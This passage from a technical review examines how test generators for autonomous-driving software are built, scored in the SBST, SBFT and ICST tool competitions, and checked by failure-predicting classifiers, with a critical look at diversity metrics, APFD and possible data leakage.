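A search like this could find no failures. Peltomäki and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this might indicate that the driver has no faults. The fuller account of WOGAN, *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), more cautiously notes that the generator only approximates the set of failing tests and isn't guaranteed to produce a failing test even if some exist.

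### Learning before the test begins

RIGAA, which Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) present in *Reinforcement Learning Informed Evolutionary Search for Autonomous Systems Testing*, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to build roads before the search begins. The agent supplies some of the roads in the first generation, so the genetic algorithm starts with some good roads. According to a summary in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), RIGAA found more vehicle failures than AmbieGen and reached good roads faster.

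AmbieGenVAE changes the space it searches. In *AmbieGenVAE at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition*, Humeniuk and Khomh (2024) first ran a genetic algorithm 50 times with a fitness function that is very quick to compute, the sharpest curvature on the road. The last generation of each run contained 200 roads, which gave them 10,000 valid roads with sharp bends, each written as 17 curvature values.

They then trained a variational autoencoder on these roads. This is a pair of neural networks, an encoder that turns a road $x$ into a vector $z$ of hidden, or latent, numbers, and a decoder that turns $z$ back into a road. The training maximises

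$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the original road accurately. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's output $q(z|x)$ moves away from a standard normal distribution $p(z)$. The penalty keeps the vectors that encode the roads close together around zero. As a result, a vector sampled from $p(z)$ usually decodes into a road like those in the training set, and a vector between two others tends to decode into a road with a shape between theirs.

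A genetic algorithm then evolves these vectors to produce the tests. It decodes each vector into a road, simulates the car driving on it, and uses the largest share of the car outside the lane as the fitness score. Variational autoencoders often compress their data, but this one uses 17 latent numbers for 17 curvatures because Humeniuk and Khomh wanted the decoder to lose as little information as possible. The autoencoder helps by rearranging the space so that a random change to a vector is more likely to give another hard, valid road.

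In 2025, Humeniuk and Khomh generalized the method into RILaST and applied it to lane keeping and to drones that avoid obstacles. RILaST found 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as the methods they compared it with.

The training set assumes that sharp bends make a road difficult, but they aren't the hardest test for every driving system. DeepDriving, for instance, slowed down for sharp bends and failed mostly in short, wide turns. In the 2024 competition, AmbieGenVAE found 49 failures per run for BeamNG.AI but only 2 for DAVE-2. Its preference for sharp bends may be one reason for the difference, although DAVE-2 also drove much more slowly.

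### Covering the combinations first

A search that follows high scores tends to return to the same kind of road. To counter this, CRAG, by Arcaini and Cetinkaya, divides the possible roads into configurations, chooses a set that covers their combinations, and searches within each configuration for a road that makes the car fail.

The first step uses combinatorial testing, an older technique for testing software with many settings. Suppose a road has four parts and each can bend left, bend right or go straight. Of the 81 possible roads, nine well-chosen ones include every combination of choices for any two parts. If a failure depends on only two parts, such as a left bend followed by a right bend, at least one of the nine contains that combination. The search then only has to find the right lengths and radii for that road. Biagiola and colleagues report that CRAG covered the widest range of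 failures for both drivers in the 2023 competition.

*RoadGen* (2024) combines basic components into whole road networks, whereas earlier tools generated components such as roundabouts, intersections and highway entries separately. Its networks could bring back the junctions that the competition rules leave out.

### Is distance from the lane centre the right score?

Many of these generators, like AsFault, reward a road for making the car stray far from the lane centre. In *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, Blattner, Birchler and colleagues object that good drivers leave the centre on purpose, moving to the outside before a bend and then turning in so that their path curves less sharply. The search may therefore give a high score to a road that the car is driving well.

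A short calculation shows how much a driver can gain. If a car can move a distance $s$ to either side of the lane centre, the widest arc it can take through a bend of radius $R$ and angle $\varphi$ has a radius of

$$R' = R + s\,\frac{1+\cos(\varphi/2)}{1-\cos(\varphi/2)}$$

A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 4 m lane can move 1.1 m to either side without crossing the edge. In a right-angle bend with a radius of 20 m, it can use this room to follow an arc with a radius of about 26 m, which lets it take the bend at 52 km/h instead of 45 km/h without sliding. A planner such as BeamNG.AI, which weighs speed against staying in its lane, could have a good reason to take the wider arc.

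The objection applies only while the car stays inside its lane, and a car that fails at a tolerance of 0.85 is almost entirely outside its lane. However, the score matters most to the search while the car is still passing, and during that time a deviation of 1.1 m gets the same score whether it comes from skilful driving or from an accident of control.

WOGAN uses the share of the car outside the lane, which doesn't have this problem but gives no guidance when the car stays inside. In *WOGAN at the SBST 2022 CPS Tool Competition*, Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) blame this for WOGAN's poor results against DAVE-2. DAVE-2 hardly left its lane on most random roads, so nearly all the examples had about the same score and the networks had little to learn from. Peltomäki and colleagues believe they should have used the distance from the car's centre to the lane edges, which still varies when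 the car is inside.

Blattner and colleagues' generator, Frenilla, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict where a car will go out of bounds. They trained it on 12,561 pieces of road from earlier simulations, each 50 m long, with a label at every point where the car had left its lane. The network processes the road's curvature step by step and gives each point a probability of failure. At its best, it identified 52% of the points where the car went out of bounds and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

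A road's fitness is the sum of these probabilities. In each generation, a genetic algorithm selects the 3,000 roads with the highest sums, then keeps the 2,000 of those that differ most from the rest. The simulator is used only after the search ends.

Blattner and colleagues simulated 1,174 of the resulting roads and estimated that a two-hour test would find about 509 failures in 798 drives, with no invalid roads. They compare this with Frenetic's 20 to 25 failures in the 2021 competition, but they didn't run Frenetic themselves, and the figures aren't comparable. Their paper gives the OOB tolerance as 15% in one place and 30% in another, while the competition used 85% or more. For the car in the example, lowering the tolerance from 85% to 30% moves the point of failure from 2.63 m to 1.64 m. Frenilla's drives were also short, at nine seconds each, so it could fit in about four times as many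 as Frenetic managed in Peltomäki and colleagues' experiment.

Many of the roads weren't really new either. The average distance from a generated road to the nearest training road was 0.15, and Frenilla treats anything below 0.2 as a duplicate. Only about 300 of the 1,174 roads were above that threshold.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that the learned score works better than distance. The learned score does avoid rewarding a car for using its lane well, but it requires data from thousands of earlier drives, including many failures. Those drives also reflect the driver that made them, so a tester would probably have to collect the data again for a new driver with different weaknesses.

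### Searching for the edge of failure

Two roads can look almost the same and give very different results. Peltomäki and colleagues show a pair of six-point roads like this. At its worst, the car was 26% outside the lane on one road and 99% outside it on the other. They remark that a human driver would do equally well on both.

DeepJanus is designed to find pairs of similar roads where the car passes on one and fails on the other. As Humeniuk and colleagues describe it, each candidate in its genetic algorithm is a pair of roads, and NSGA-II works on two objectives. The first favours pairs whose roads are similar to each other but different from the pairs already found. DeepJanus measures similarity with the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. The second objective uses the car's greatest deviation from the lane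 centre to bring the pair closer to the border between passing and failing.

A pair of similar roads, one that the car fails and one that it passes, is more informative than a single failure. If a car fails on a road with ten bends, an engineer has to work out which bend mattered. If the car passes after one bend is made slightly wider, the engineer has much less to search through. Pairs also show how good a driver is, because a better driver should reach its limit only on harder roads.

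Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, apply the same idea to a fixed road. Their tool, GenBo, varies the car's starting position, direction and speed. It begins with a pair of similar starting states from which the driver succeeds. It then alters them repeatedly to make a sequence of pairs and runs the last one. If both drives fail, it tries a pair in the middle and keeps halving the sequence until it finds a pair in which one drive succeeds and the other fails. For a sequence of 16 pairs, this takes about four or five steps.

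Biagiola and Tonella then used the failures to improve the driver. They kept the starting states from which an expert driver could still recover, recorded the expert's steering, and retrained two DAVE-2 models with the extra data. On separate test tracks, the retrained models succeeded up to three times as often on average. The original training data may have contained few examples of recovering from a bad position, so this gain might be smaller for a better-trained driver.

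## How are generators compared, and do many failures mean many different faults?

Developers test their own generators with different drivers, time limits and OOB tolerances, so the failure counts they publish are hard to compare. From 2021 to 2024, yearly competitions tested every generator under the same conditions. In the 2025 edition, the task was to choose among existing roads instead of generating new ones.

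### How the competitions worked

Each team submitted a generator. The organisers' framework checked its roads, simulated the valid ones in BeamNG.tech and returned the results, which the generator could use to design its next road. This continued until the time ran out. Invalid roads didn't count as failures.

| Year | Tools | Drivers | Time per run | Runs per tool | Measure of variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
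| 2021 | 5 | BeamNG.AI with and without a speed limit | 2 h with, 5 h without | 10 with, 5 without | Sparseness of the failing roads |
| 2022 | 6 | BeamNG.AI, DAVE-2 | 1 h to generate, 2 h to simulate | 10 for each driver | Map with two features |
| 2023 | 6 | BeamNG.AI, DAVE-2 | 3 h | 6 and 5 | Map with four features |
| 2024 | 3 | BeamNG.AI, DAVE-2 | 3 h | 6 for each driver | Map with four features, and clusters |

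The organisers repeated the runs because generators rely on chance. *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) reports that GABExploit, a genetic algorithm designed to maximise failures, found more than 80 in some runs and none in others. A single run could have placed it near the top or last. Repetition takes a lot of computing time, though. The 2023 competition needed 66 three-hour runs, or 198 hours, and five or six runs still provide little information about a tool as erratic as GABExploit.

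In 2023 and 2024, teams could practise on both drivers, but the organisers kept the final settings secret. This should have made it harder to tune a tool to one speed limit or tolerance. In 2024, though, Biagiola and Klikovits reused the 2023 settings, which the 2023 report had already published, so a team could have guessed them.

### Why a count of failures misleads

Suppose a driver brakes too late before right-hand bends with a radius below 20 m. Once a generator has found one such road, it can move one of the road's points by ten centimetres and probably get another failure. An engineer would learn little more from a hundred such failures than from the first. A generator could have used such small changes to exploit the corner-cutting defect that Fierbeck found in BeamNG.AI.

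The organisers therefore measured variety from the start. In 2021 they took the 60 m of road around each failure and calculated the sparseness of the set $S$ of all failures:

$$\text{sparseness} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \max_{j \in S} \text{dist}(i,j)$$

The formula averages the distance from each failure to the failure least like it. The distance is a weighted version of the Levenshtein distance that DeepJanus uses.

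A single unusual failure can dominate this average. If 99 failures are identical and one is 10 units away from them, every failure is 10 units from the one farthest from it, so the sparseness is 10. If 100 failures are spread evenly along a line 10 units long, the sparseness is only about 7.5, although the set is much more varied. This may help explain how Swat, a generator that strings random segments together, reached high sparseness in 2021 with very few failures.

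Frenetic had the highest sparseness and was one of the two tools that found by far the most failures, but it also mirrored and reversed failing roads, which may have inflated its sparseness. Panichella and colleagues acknowledged that there was no established way to compare generators and called for better measures.

The 2022 score gave 60% of its weight to the variety of failures, 20% to the speed of generation and 20% to the share of valid roads. With DAVE-2 driving, EvoMBT scored 0.200 because all its roads were valid, even though its variety score was zero. AdaFrenetic had a small variety score but produced many invalid roads, so it got only 0.044. From 2023, the organisers ranked tools only by the variety of their failures.

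### The feature map

A feature map is a grid in which each axis is a measurable property of a test. Each failed test goes into the cell that matches its values, and the competition counts the filled cells. A hundred nearly identical failures usually fill one cell or a few neighbouring ones.

Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) brought the idea to road testing in *DeepHyperion*. Their generator picks a filled cell at random, alters the road in it and simulates the result. It keeps the new road if that road falls in an empty cell or makes the car stray further than the road already in its cell. Because every filled cell is equally likely to be picked, the search spreads across the map, whereas most genetic algorithms favour the highest-scoring roads.

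To choose the axes, the four researchers rated 440 random roads on properties such as how smooth the turns were, then looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The radius of the sharpest bend correlated at 0.58 with their smoothness ratings, and the number of directions a road covers correlated at 0.66 with their orientation ratings. These correlations are moderate, so the axes only roughly capture what the researchers saw. Zohdinasab later called the need for human experts to define the features a limitation, and presented DeepTheia, a generator that extracts features automatically.

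The competitions of 2023 and 2024 used four features, which Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, had assessed for a faster version of DeepHyperion:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Direction coverage | How many compass directions the road takes; DeepHyperion counts sectors of 10 degrees |
| Maximum curvature | One divided by the radius of the sharpest bend |
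| Variation of steering angle | Standard deviation of the car's steering angles |
| Mean lateral position | Average distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane |

Biagiola and colleagues divided the range of each of the four features into ten intervals, which gives 10,000 cells. They calculated the features only from 30 m before the failure to 30 m after it, since most of a long road has nothing to do with the failure. A car covers those 60 m in about three seconds at 70 km/h and nine seconds at 25 km/h.

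Many cells must stay empty because some combinations are impossible. A road whose sharpest bend has a radius of 50 m can turn by at most 69 degrees over a distance of 60 m, so its low curvature rules out high direction coverage.

The borders between cells are arbitrary. If the failures have curvatures from 0.02 to 0.07 per metre, each interval is 0.005 wide. Bends with radii of 20 m and 22 m then fall into different intervals, while bends of 41 m and 49 m share one. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) reviewed general measures of variety. They require a good measure to have monotonicity, uniqueness and continuity, and none of the existing measures they reviewed had all three. A count of filled cells lacks continuity, because a tiny change to a road can move it across a border and change the score.

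### The 2023 results

A tool's score for one run is the number of cells it filled, divided by the number of cells that all tools together filled in all their runs with that driver:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{|C_i|}{|C_A|}$$

The final score is the average over a tool's runs, added up for the two drivers.

| Tool | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, DAVE-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
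| CRAG | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
| Spirale | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

Biagiola and colleagues also list a score for each driver, but the two columns appear to be swapped. As printed, WOGAN scored much better with DAVE-2 than with BeamNG.AI, even though it found less than one failure per run with DAVE-2 and 23 with BeamNG.AI.

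The final scores rank the tools in the same order as a count of BeamNG.AI's failures. Biagiola and colleagues take the similar trend in failures and filled cells as a sign that the tools found quite diverse failures. The trends are also similar because a tool that finds two failures can fill at most two cells, however different the failures are. When tools find such different numbers of failures, counting cells will often rank them much as counting failures does.

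A tool's score also depends on which other tools took part. Suppose tool X fills 10 cells for the first driver and 2 for the second, while tool Y fills 5 and 4. If all tools together fill 100 cells for the first driver and 20 for the second, X scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and Y scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so Y ranks higher. If another tool then fills 60 new cells for the second driver, X's score falls to 0.125 and Y's to 0.10. X now ranks higher, although both tools still fill the same cells as before. For the same reason, scores from different years aren't comparable.

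### Clusters and the 2024 result

In 2024, Biagiola and Klikovits added a measure that doesn't need fixed cell borders. They described each failure by the same four features and pooled the failures of all tools and runs for each driver. They then mapped the failures to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together. K-means, a standard clustering method, divided the failures into $K$ groups, each around its own centre. They chose $K$ using the silhouette score, which is high when items are close to their own group and far from the others.

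This gives two numbers for each run. Coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one of the tool's failures. Entropy measures how evenly its failures are spread over the clusters:

$$\text{entropy} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the tool's failures that fall into cluster $j$. The result is 0 if all failures are in one cluster and 1 if every cluster has the same number of failures. The score for one driver is half the feature map score plus a quarter each of coverage and entropy, and the final score is the average of the two drivers' scores.

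| Tool and driver | Roads per run | Failures per run | Feature map | Coverage | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptAngle, BeamNG.AI | 366 | 167.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| AmbieGenVAE, BeamNG.AI | 343 | 48.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| CRAG, BeamNG.AI | 312 | 41.2 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| OptAngle, DAVE-2 | 243 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| AmbieGenVAE, DAVE-2 | 232 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
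| CRAG, DAVE-2 | 204 | 16.8 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

OptAngle made BeamNG.AI fail on almost half its roads, far more often than the other tools did. Its score was nevertheless the lowest:

$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.15 + 0.25 \times 0.54 \approx 0.20$$

AmbieGenVAE had a feature map score of 0.30, more than twice OptAngle's, with 49 failures to OptAngle's 167. Those 49 failures can have filled at most 49 cells per run, so OptAngle's lower score means its 167 failures filled at most about 21 cells per run, an average of at least roughly eight failures per cell. Ranking the generators by failure count would have put OptAngle ahead despite this repetition.

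However, a tool's entropy score can fall when it finds more failures. Suppose there are four clusters and a tool finds one failure in each. Its entropy is 1. If it then finds 96 more failures in the first cluster, its entropy falls to 0.12, even though it still has the original four. *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?* argues that a measure of variety should never fall when a tester adds a road. Penalising repetition may be reasonable in a competition, because each repeat uses simulation time, but it means that a tool can rank below one that found only some of the same failures.

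The number of clusters must also have differed greatly between the two drivers. Biagiola and Klikovits don't give it, but their scores put limits on it. If a tool's failures fall into a share $c$ of $K$ clusters, its entropy can't be higher than $1 + \log c / \log K$. For BeamNG.AI, AmbieGenVAE's coverage of 0.26 and entropy of 0.70 therefore require at least about 75 clusters. For DAVE-2, AmbieGenVAE covered 35% of the clusters with 2.3 failures per run, so there can't have been more than about six.

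CRAG's coverage of 0.96 for DAVE-2 therefore means it usually found failures in all of a handful of clusters, while AmbieGenVAE's 0.26 for BeamNG.AI means it found failures in about 20 clusters or more. The final score averages the scores for the two drivers as if they were on the same scale, and the DAVE-2 results decided the contest. CRAG scored 0.01 lower than AmbieGenVAE with BeamNG.AI but 0.36 higher with DAVE-2, and won with 0.41 against 0.24. OptAngle came last with 0.13. CRAG also found about seven times as many DAVE-2 failures as AmbieGenVAE, so its lead with that driver wasn't due only to the scoring.

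### Do different-looking failures have different causes?

In ordinary software, a fault is a mistake in the code, and two failures have the same fault if one correction removes both. The competitions' measures compare the shape of the road and the movement of the car, not the causes of the failures, so they can make one fault look like several or several look like one.

One fault can cause failures in many cells. A driver that always brakes too late will slide out of a 60-degree bend and a 150-degree bend. The 150-degree bend covers more directions, and the steering will probably vary by a different amount, so the failures land in different cells. Mean lateral position includes the slide itself, so if the same mistake makes the car slide 3 m on one road and 6 m on another, the two failures may count as different.

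Two faults can also share a cell. None of the four features distinguishes left from right, so a car that drifts into the oncoming lane in a left bend can have the same values as one that runs onto the grass in an equally sharp right bend, although the causes may differ.

DeepHyperion's results illustrate how much the numbers of failures, cells and faults can differ. Zohdinasab and colleagues used it to test DAVE-2 in ten-hour runs, with a map that had mean lateral position on one axis and variation of steering angle on the other. It found an average of 183 failures in 53 cells per run. The cells in which more than 80% of the tests failed formed a clear region, where the car drove close to the edge of the lane and its steering angle varied a lot. All the failures in that region could come from one weakness, such as poor recovery after a small error. A map based only on the number of turns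 and the sharpest bend had no such region.

Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that measurements of the car's behaviour may therefore describe the conditions for failure better than road shape does. This is partly true by definition, since a car that drives close to the edge of its lane has already come close to failing. An engineer would still need to find out why the car was near the edge.

The 2021 event also had a contest for tools that test Java programs, where the organisers could measure fault detection more directly. They planted small errors in the programs and counted how many each tool's tests detected. With two minutes per program, the best tool detected 72.7%. The driving contest had no planted errors, so nobody knew how many faults there were to find.

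Testers could try something similar with driving software, for example by using damaged copies of DAVE-2 like those Jahangirova and colleagues made. If a generator exposed 30 of 50 known kinds of damage, that score wouldn't depend on cells or on other entrants. But artificial damage may not resemble the faults that arise in normal training.

Retraining could also help to separate causes. In *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024) aimed a search at chosen combinations of features and trained the driver further on the resulting failures, which improved it significantly. A tester could retrain a driver on failures from one cluster and check whether it still fails in the others. If failures in two clusters disappear together, they probably shared a cause, although extra training can also improve a driver in general.

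### Do varied roads lead to varied driving?

A more modest reason to value variety is that different roads should make the car do different things. Testers relied on this assumption for years without checking it. In 2022, Klikovits and colleagues published a registered report with a plan to test it. In a registered report, researchers describe their method before they have results, which makes it harder to adapt the question to the findings.

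The plan covered 47 measures of road variety. Of these, 45 combined one of nine ways to calculate the distance between two roads with one of five ways to turn those distances into a single number for a whole test suite. The other two measured a suite directly, for instance by the area of the smallest convex shape that contains all its roads. The data came from more than 97,000 roads from the 2022 competition, each driven by BeamNG.AI or DAVE-2.

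The researchers planned to measure how varied the driving was using the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and lateral position. The mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each give 20 numbers per drive, and two drives are similar if their numbers are close. The researchers would then draw random suites of 10, 20, 50 and 100 roads and check whether suites with more varied roads also had more varied driving.

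Whether two roads count as different tests depends partly on the driver. For BeamNG.AI, a road that runs north is the same test as an identical road that runs east. DAVE-2's camera images change with the position of the sun and the car's own shadow, so the plan included analyzing DAVE-2's roads both with and without rotating them to match.

Klikovits and colleagues published the results in June 2026 under the same title, *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, with 53 measures instead of 47. They found that the variety of the roads correlated strongly with the variety of the driving. The feature map had the strongest correlation, at 0.95, and took very little time to compute. The correlations also held for suites with roads of different lengths.

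This is good evidence for using varied roads and for choosing them with the feature map, which takes little computation. The correlation of 0.95 would be weaker evidence if it came from pooling suites of different sizes. A suite of 100 roads will usually contain more kinds of road and more kinds of driving than a suite of 10, so the two would correlate even if the choice of roads made no difference.

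The correlation also concerns driving in general, not failures. A test suite can make the car turn gently, brake hard and drive fast on straight roads without leaving its lane. Fierbeck's novelty search, for instance, rewarded variety between roads and produced fewer failures than random generation.

Testers can also use variety to choose which roads to remove from a suite. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) proposes a filter that drops roads on which the car behaves equivalently, without reducing the suite's ability to expose failures. It is harder to check whether the remaining roads still expose every distinct fault, because two drives can look equivalent but fail for different reasons.

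## Can a failing road be recognised before it is simulated?

Simulating a drive takes far longer than generating a road. If a road's shape were enough to predict the test result, a tester could simulate only the roads likely to make the car fail. Since 2021, researchers have trained classifiers, programs that sort items into groups, to make this prediction.

In test selection, the tester runs only the roads that the classifier marks as likely failures. In test prioritisation, the tester runs all the roads, starting with those most likely to fail, which helps if time runs out. Mistakes do more harm in selection, because the tester misses the failure on a skipped road entirely instead of finding it later. Both techniques come from regression testing, in which developers rerun existing tests after changing their software to check that it still works.

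### Classifying roads by their features

SDC-Scissor, the tool that Khatiri and colleagues built, describes each road by 16 numbers. Six are the road's length, the direct distance from start to finish, the total angle of its turns, and the numbers of left turns, right turns and straights. The other ten are the mean, median, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the turns' angles and radii. The researchers generated about 8,500 random roads with AsFault and recorded 14,100 drives on them. They then trained four standard classifiers, including logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

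The paper's headline result is an accuracy of up to 93.4%. But 96% of the roads in that experiment made the car fail, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right more often. A constant guess also beats the best classifier for two of the other three drivers:

| Driver | Roads that failed | Best classifier's accuracy | Constant guess's accuracy | Roads flagged by that classifier that failed |
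|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 26% | 66% | 74% | 43% |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 45% | 71% | 55% | 78% |
| BeamNG.AI, reckless | 96% | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| Driver.AI | 19% | 57% | 81% | 22% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here, since a program that always predicts a pass selects no tests, however accurate it is. The last column is more useful. For the cautious BeamNG.AI, 43% of flagged roads failed, compared with 26% of random ones. For Driver.AI, flagged roads failed at almost the same rate as random ones. The gain for the moderate setting is smaller than it looks, because the published error rates imply that about 55% of the roads in that test set failed, not 45%.

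Even a mediocre classifier can save time when failures are rare. From a pool in which 5% of the roads made the moderate BeamNG.AI fail, random selection took 171 tests and 141 minutes of simulation to find ten failures. Logistic regression took about 99 tests and 84 minutes. By Khatiri and colleagues' table, SDC-Scissor reduced the time spent on passing tests by 42% in this pool and by 72% in a pool where most roads failed. They write that the reduction was 170%, which is impossible because a reduction can't exceed 100%.

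The classifier was also placed between AsFault's random generator and the simulator, so that only roads it predicted would fail were simulated. In six hours, this setup found 265 failures in 405 drives, while the unfiltered generator found 195 in 472.

The most informative feature was the radius of the tightest turn. The average angle of the turns told the classifiers almost nothing.

### Treating the road as a sequence

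A list of averages leaves out the order of the bends. A sharp bend at the start of a road is easy because the car is still moving slowly, but the same bend after a long straight may send it off the road. In *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars*, Güllü, Shah and Pfahl (2025) kept the order by describing each road as a sequence of short segments, each with its length and its change of direction from the previous segment.

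They fed the sequence to ITS4SDC, a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM is a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. ITS4SDC processes each road in both directions because BeamNG.AI adjusts its speed to the bends ahead.

The dataset contained 10,000 roads generated by Frenetic. BeamNG.AI drove them at the moderate setting, with a speed limit of 120 km/h and an OOB tolerance of 0.5, and failed on 3,853. The network classified 87% of the held-out roads correctly. The published rates imply that it recognised about 80% of the failing roads, and that about 83% of the roads it flagged did fail. SDC-Scissor's classifiers averaged 61% accuracy on the same data, which is what predicting a pass for every road would achieve.

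On a second set of 3,559 valid roads, with the same generator, driver and settings, the LSTM's accuracy fell to 63%. This was no better than always predicting a pass, since 62.5% of these roads were passes. Güllü and colleagues suggest that the second set was too small to train a neural network. But accuracy on the second set was also 63% when they trained the network on all 10,000 roads of the first, so a lack of training data can't be the whole explanation.

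The second set's verdicts may have been unreliable, or the first result may have been inflated. Frenetic makes variants of failing roads, so a random split can put near copies in both the training and the test data.

### SensoDat and the 2025 competitions

Comparing such tools used to require a new round of simulations. Birchler, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) ran 32,580 tests in BeamNG.tech and published the results in *SensoDat*, so anyone can check a prediction against the recorded outcome. AmbieGen generated 12,496 of the roads, Frenetic 12,135, and FreneticV, a version of Frenetic that produces fewer invalid roads, 7,949. Each record contains the car's position over time and the readings of 81 simulated sensors, which measure quantities such as wheel speed, steering and brake temperature.

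The car failed 12,654 of the tests, or 39%. Birchler and colleagues chose an out-of-bounds tolerance of 0.5 to get a fairly even mix of passes and failures. Someone testing good driving software would expect far fewer failures.

For the selection competition at ICST 2025, a software testing conference, Birchler and colleagues split each of SensoDat's 36 collections into 80% that the tools could learn from and 20% that they had to select tests from. The baseline picked each test with a probability of one half.

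| Tool | Tests selected, on average | Selected tests that failed | Simulation time per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 65 s |
| DRVN | 14 | 74% | 73 s |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 116 s |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 129 s |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 124 s |
| Random | 88 | 38% | 156 s |

ITS4SDC came first on both measures of cost-effectiveness. It took only 0.3 seconds to initialise, so it must have been trained beforehand. If it was trained only on the 10,000 roads of its own first dataset, the result is good evidence that its predictions also work on other roads. However, SensoDat was already public, so a tool could also have been trained on the test roads.

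None of the competition's measures penalises a tool for missing failures. The average collection had about 181 tests to select from, roughly 70 of which failed. ITS4SDC found about 55 of these failures and DRVN about 10, yet the share of selected tests that failed differs by only six percentage points between the two tools. A tool that selected only one test would have scored 100% on this measure if that test failed.

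DRVN may have selected fewer failing roads to get more varied ones. *DRVN at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) describes a tool that uses a convolutional neural network to find likely failures and aims to diversify the roads it selects. The competition's "diversity" score couldn't reward this variety because it was the mean curvature of the selected roads, so fifty copies of one winding road would score higher than fifty different gentle ones. The lack of a clear difference between the tools' diversity scores therefore doesn't show whether any of them repeatedly selected the same kind of failure.

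*SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) reports that a parallel contest at the SBFT workshop drew only one entrant, a transformer-based test selector. Aryan (2025), in *RoadGeom Transformer-SDCTest at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition*, describes its performance as strong, but only 19% of the tests it selected failed. Random selection reached twice that share in the ICST contest, so the tool did worse than chance if the two contests used similar tests.

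### Putting the tests in order

In 2026 the task changed to prioritisation. *SBFT/ICST Tool Competition*, by Prakash, Birchler and colleagues, describes the interface. A tool first receives some roads with their verdicts, then a suite of roads without verdicts, which it returns in order of priority. The interface provides no information about the car or its driver.

The main score was APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. If a suite has $n$ tests, $m$ of them fail, and the $i$-th failure is in position $TF_i$, then

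$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} TF_i}{n\,m} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

Suppose two of ten tests fail. If the failing tests run first and third, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85, but if they run eighth and tenth, it is 1 − 18/20 + 1/20 = 0.15. The score counts failing tests, although its name refers to faults.

*ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on suites of 10 to 200 tests drawn at random from SensoDat. It also lists ITEP4SDC, the only entrant in that year's SBFT contest.

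| Tool | Average APFD | Suites it managed to order |
|---|---|---|
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 100% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 14% |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 14% |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 100% |
| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 100% |
| Random order | 0.50 | 100% |

RoadFury had the highest score and produced a valid order every time, taking 0.42 seconds per suite on average. Simulating the roads in its order revealed the last failure after 55 minutes, compared with 96 minutes for a random order. ITEP4SDC failed to order 35,659 of 41,600 suites, and Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, could not say why. The scores for ITEP4SDC and EagleSemble cover only the suites each tool ordered.

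A score of 0.80 is much closer to perfect than it looks. Even if all the failures come first, they still take up the first $m$ positions, so the highest possible APFD is $1 - m/2n$. With 39% of tests failing, as in SensoDat, that is 0.81. If $p$ is the share of failing tests and $a$ is the share of pairs, each made up of one failing and one passing test, that a tool puts in the right order, then

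$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{p}{2} - (1-p)(1-a)$$

RoadFury's score means it put the failing road first in about 99 of 100 such pairs, compared with about 94 for RTE4SDC and about 70 for KSERESNET.

Getting 99 of 100 pairs right would be remarkable on unfamiliar roads, especially as a small change to a road can turn a pass into a failure, but some of the tools were trained on roads in the test. Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026), in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*, trained their network on SensoDat. Aquilino, Ritacco and Riccio (2026), in *EagleSemble at the ICST 2026 Tool Competition*, used 90% of it, so their tool had been trained on most of the roads in the average contest suite. The ICST report doesn't specify RoadFury's training data. Until someone tests these tools on new roads, we can't tell whether they are predicting failures or recalling roads from their training data.

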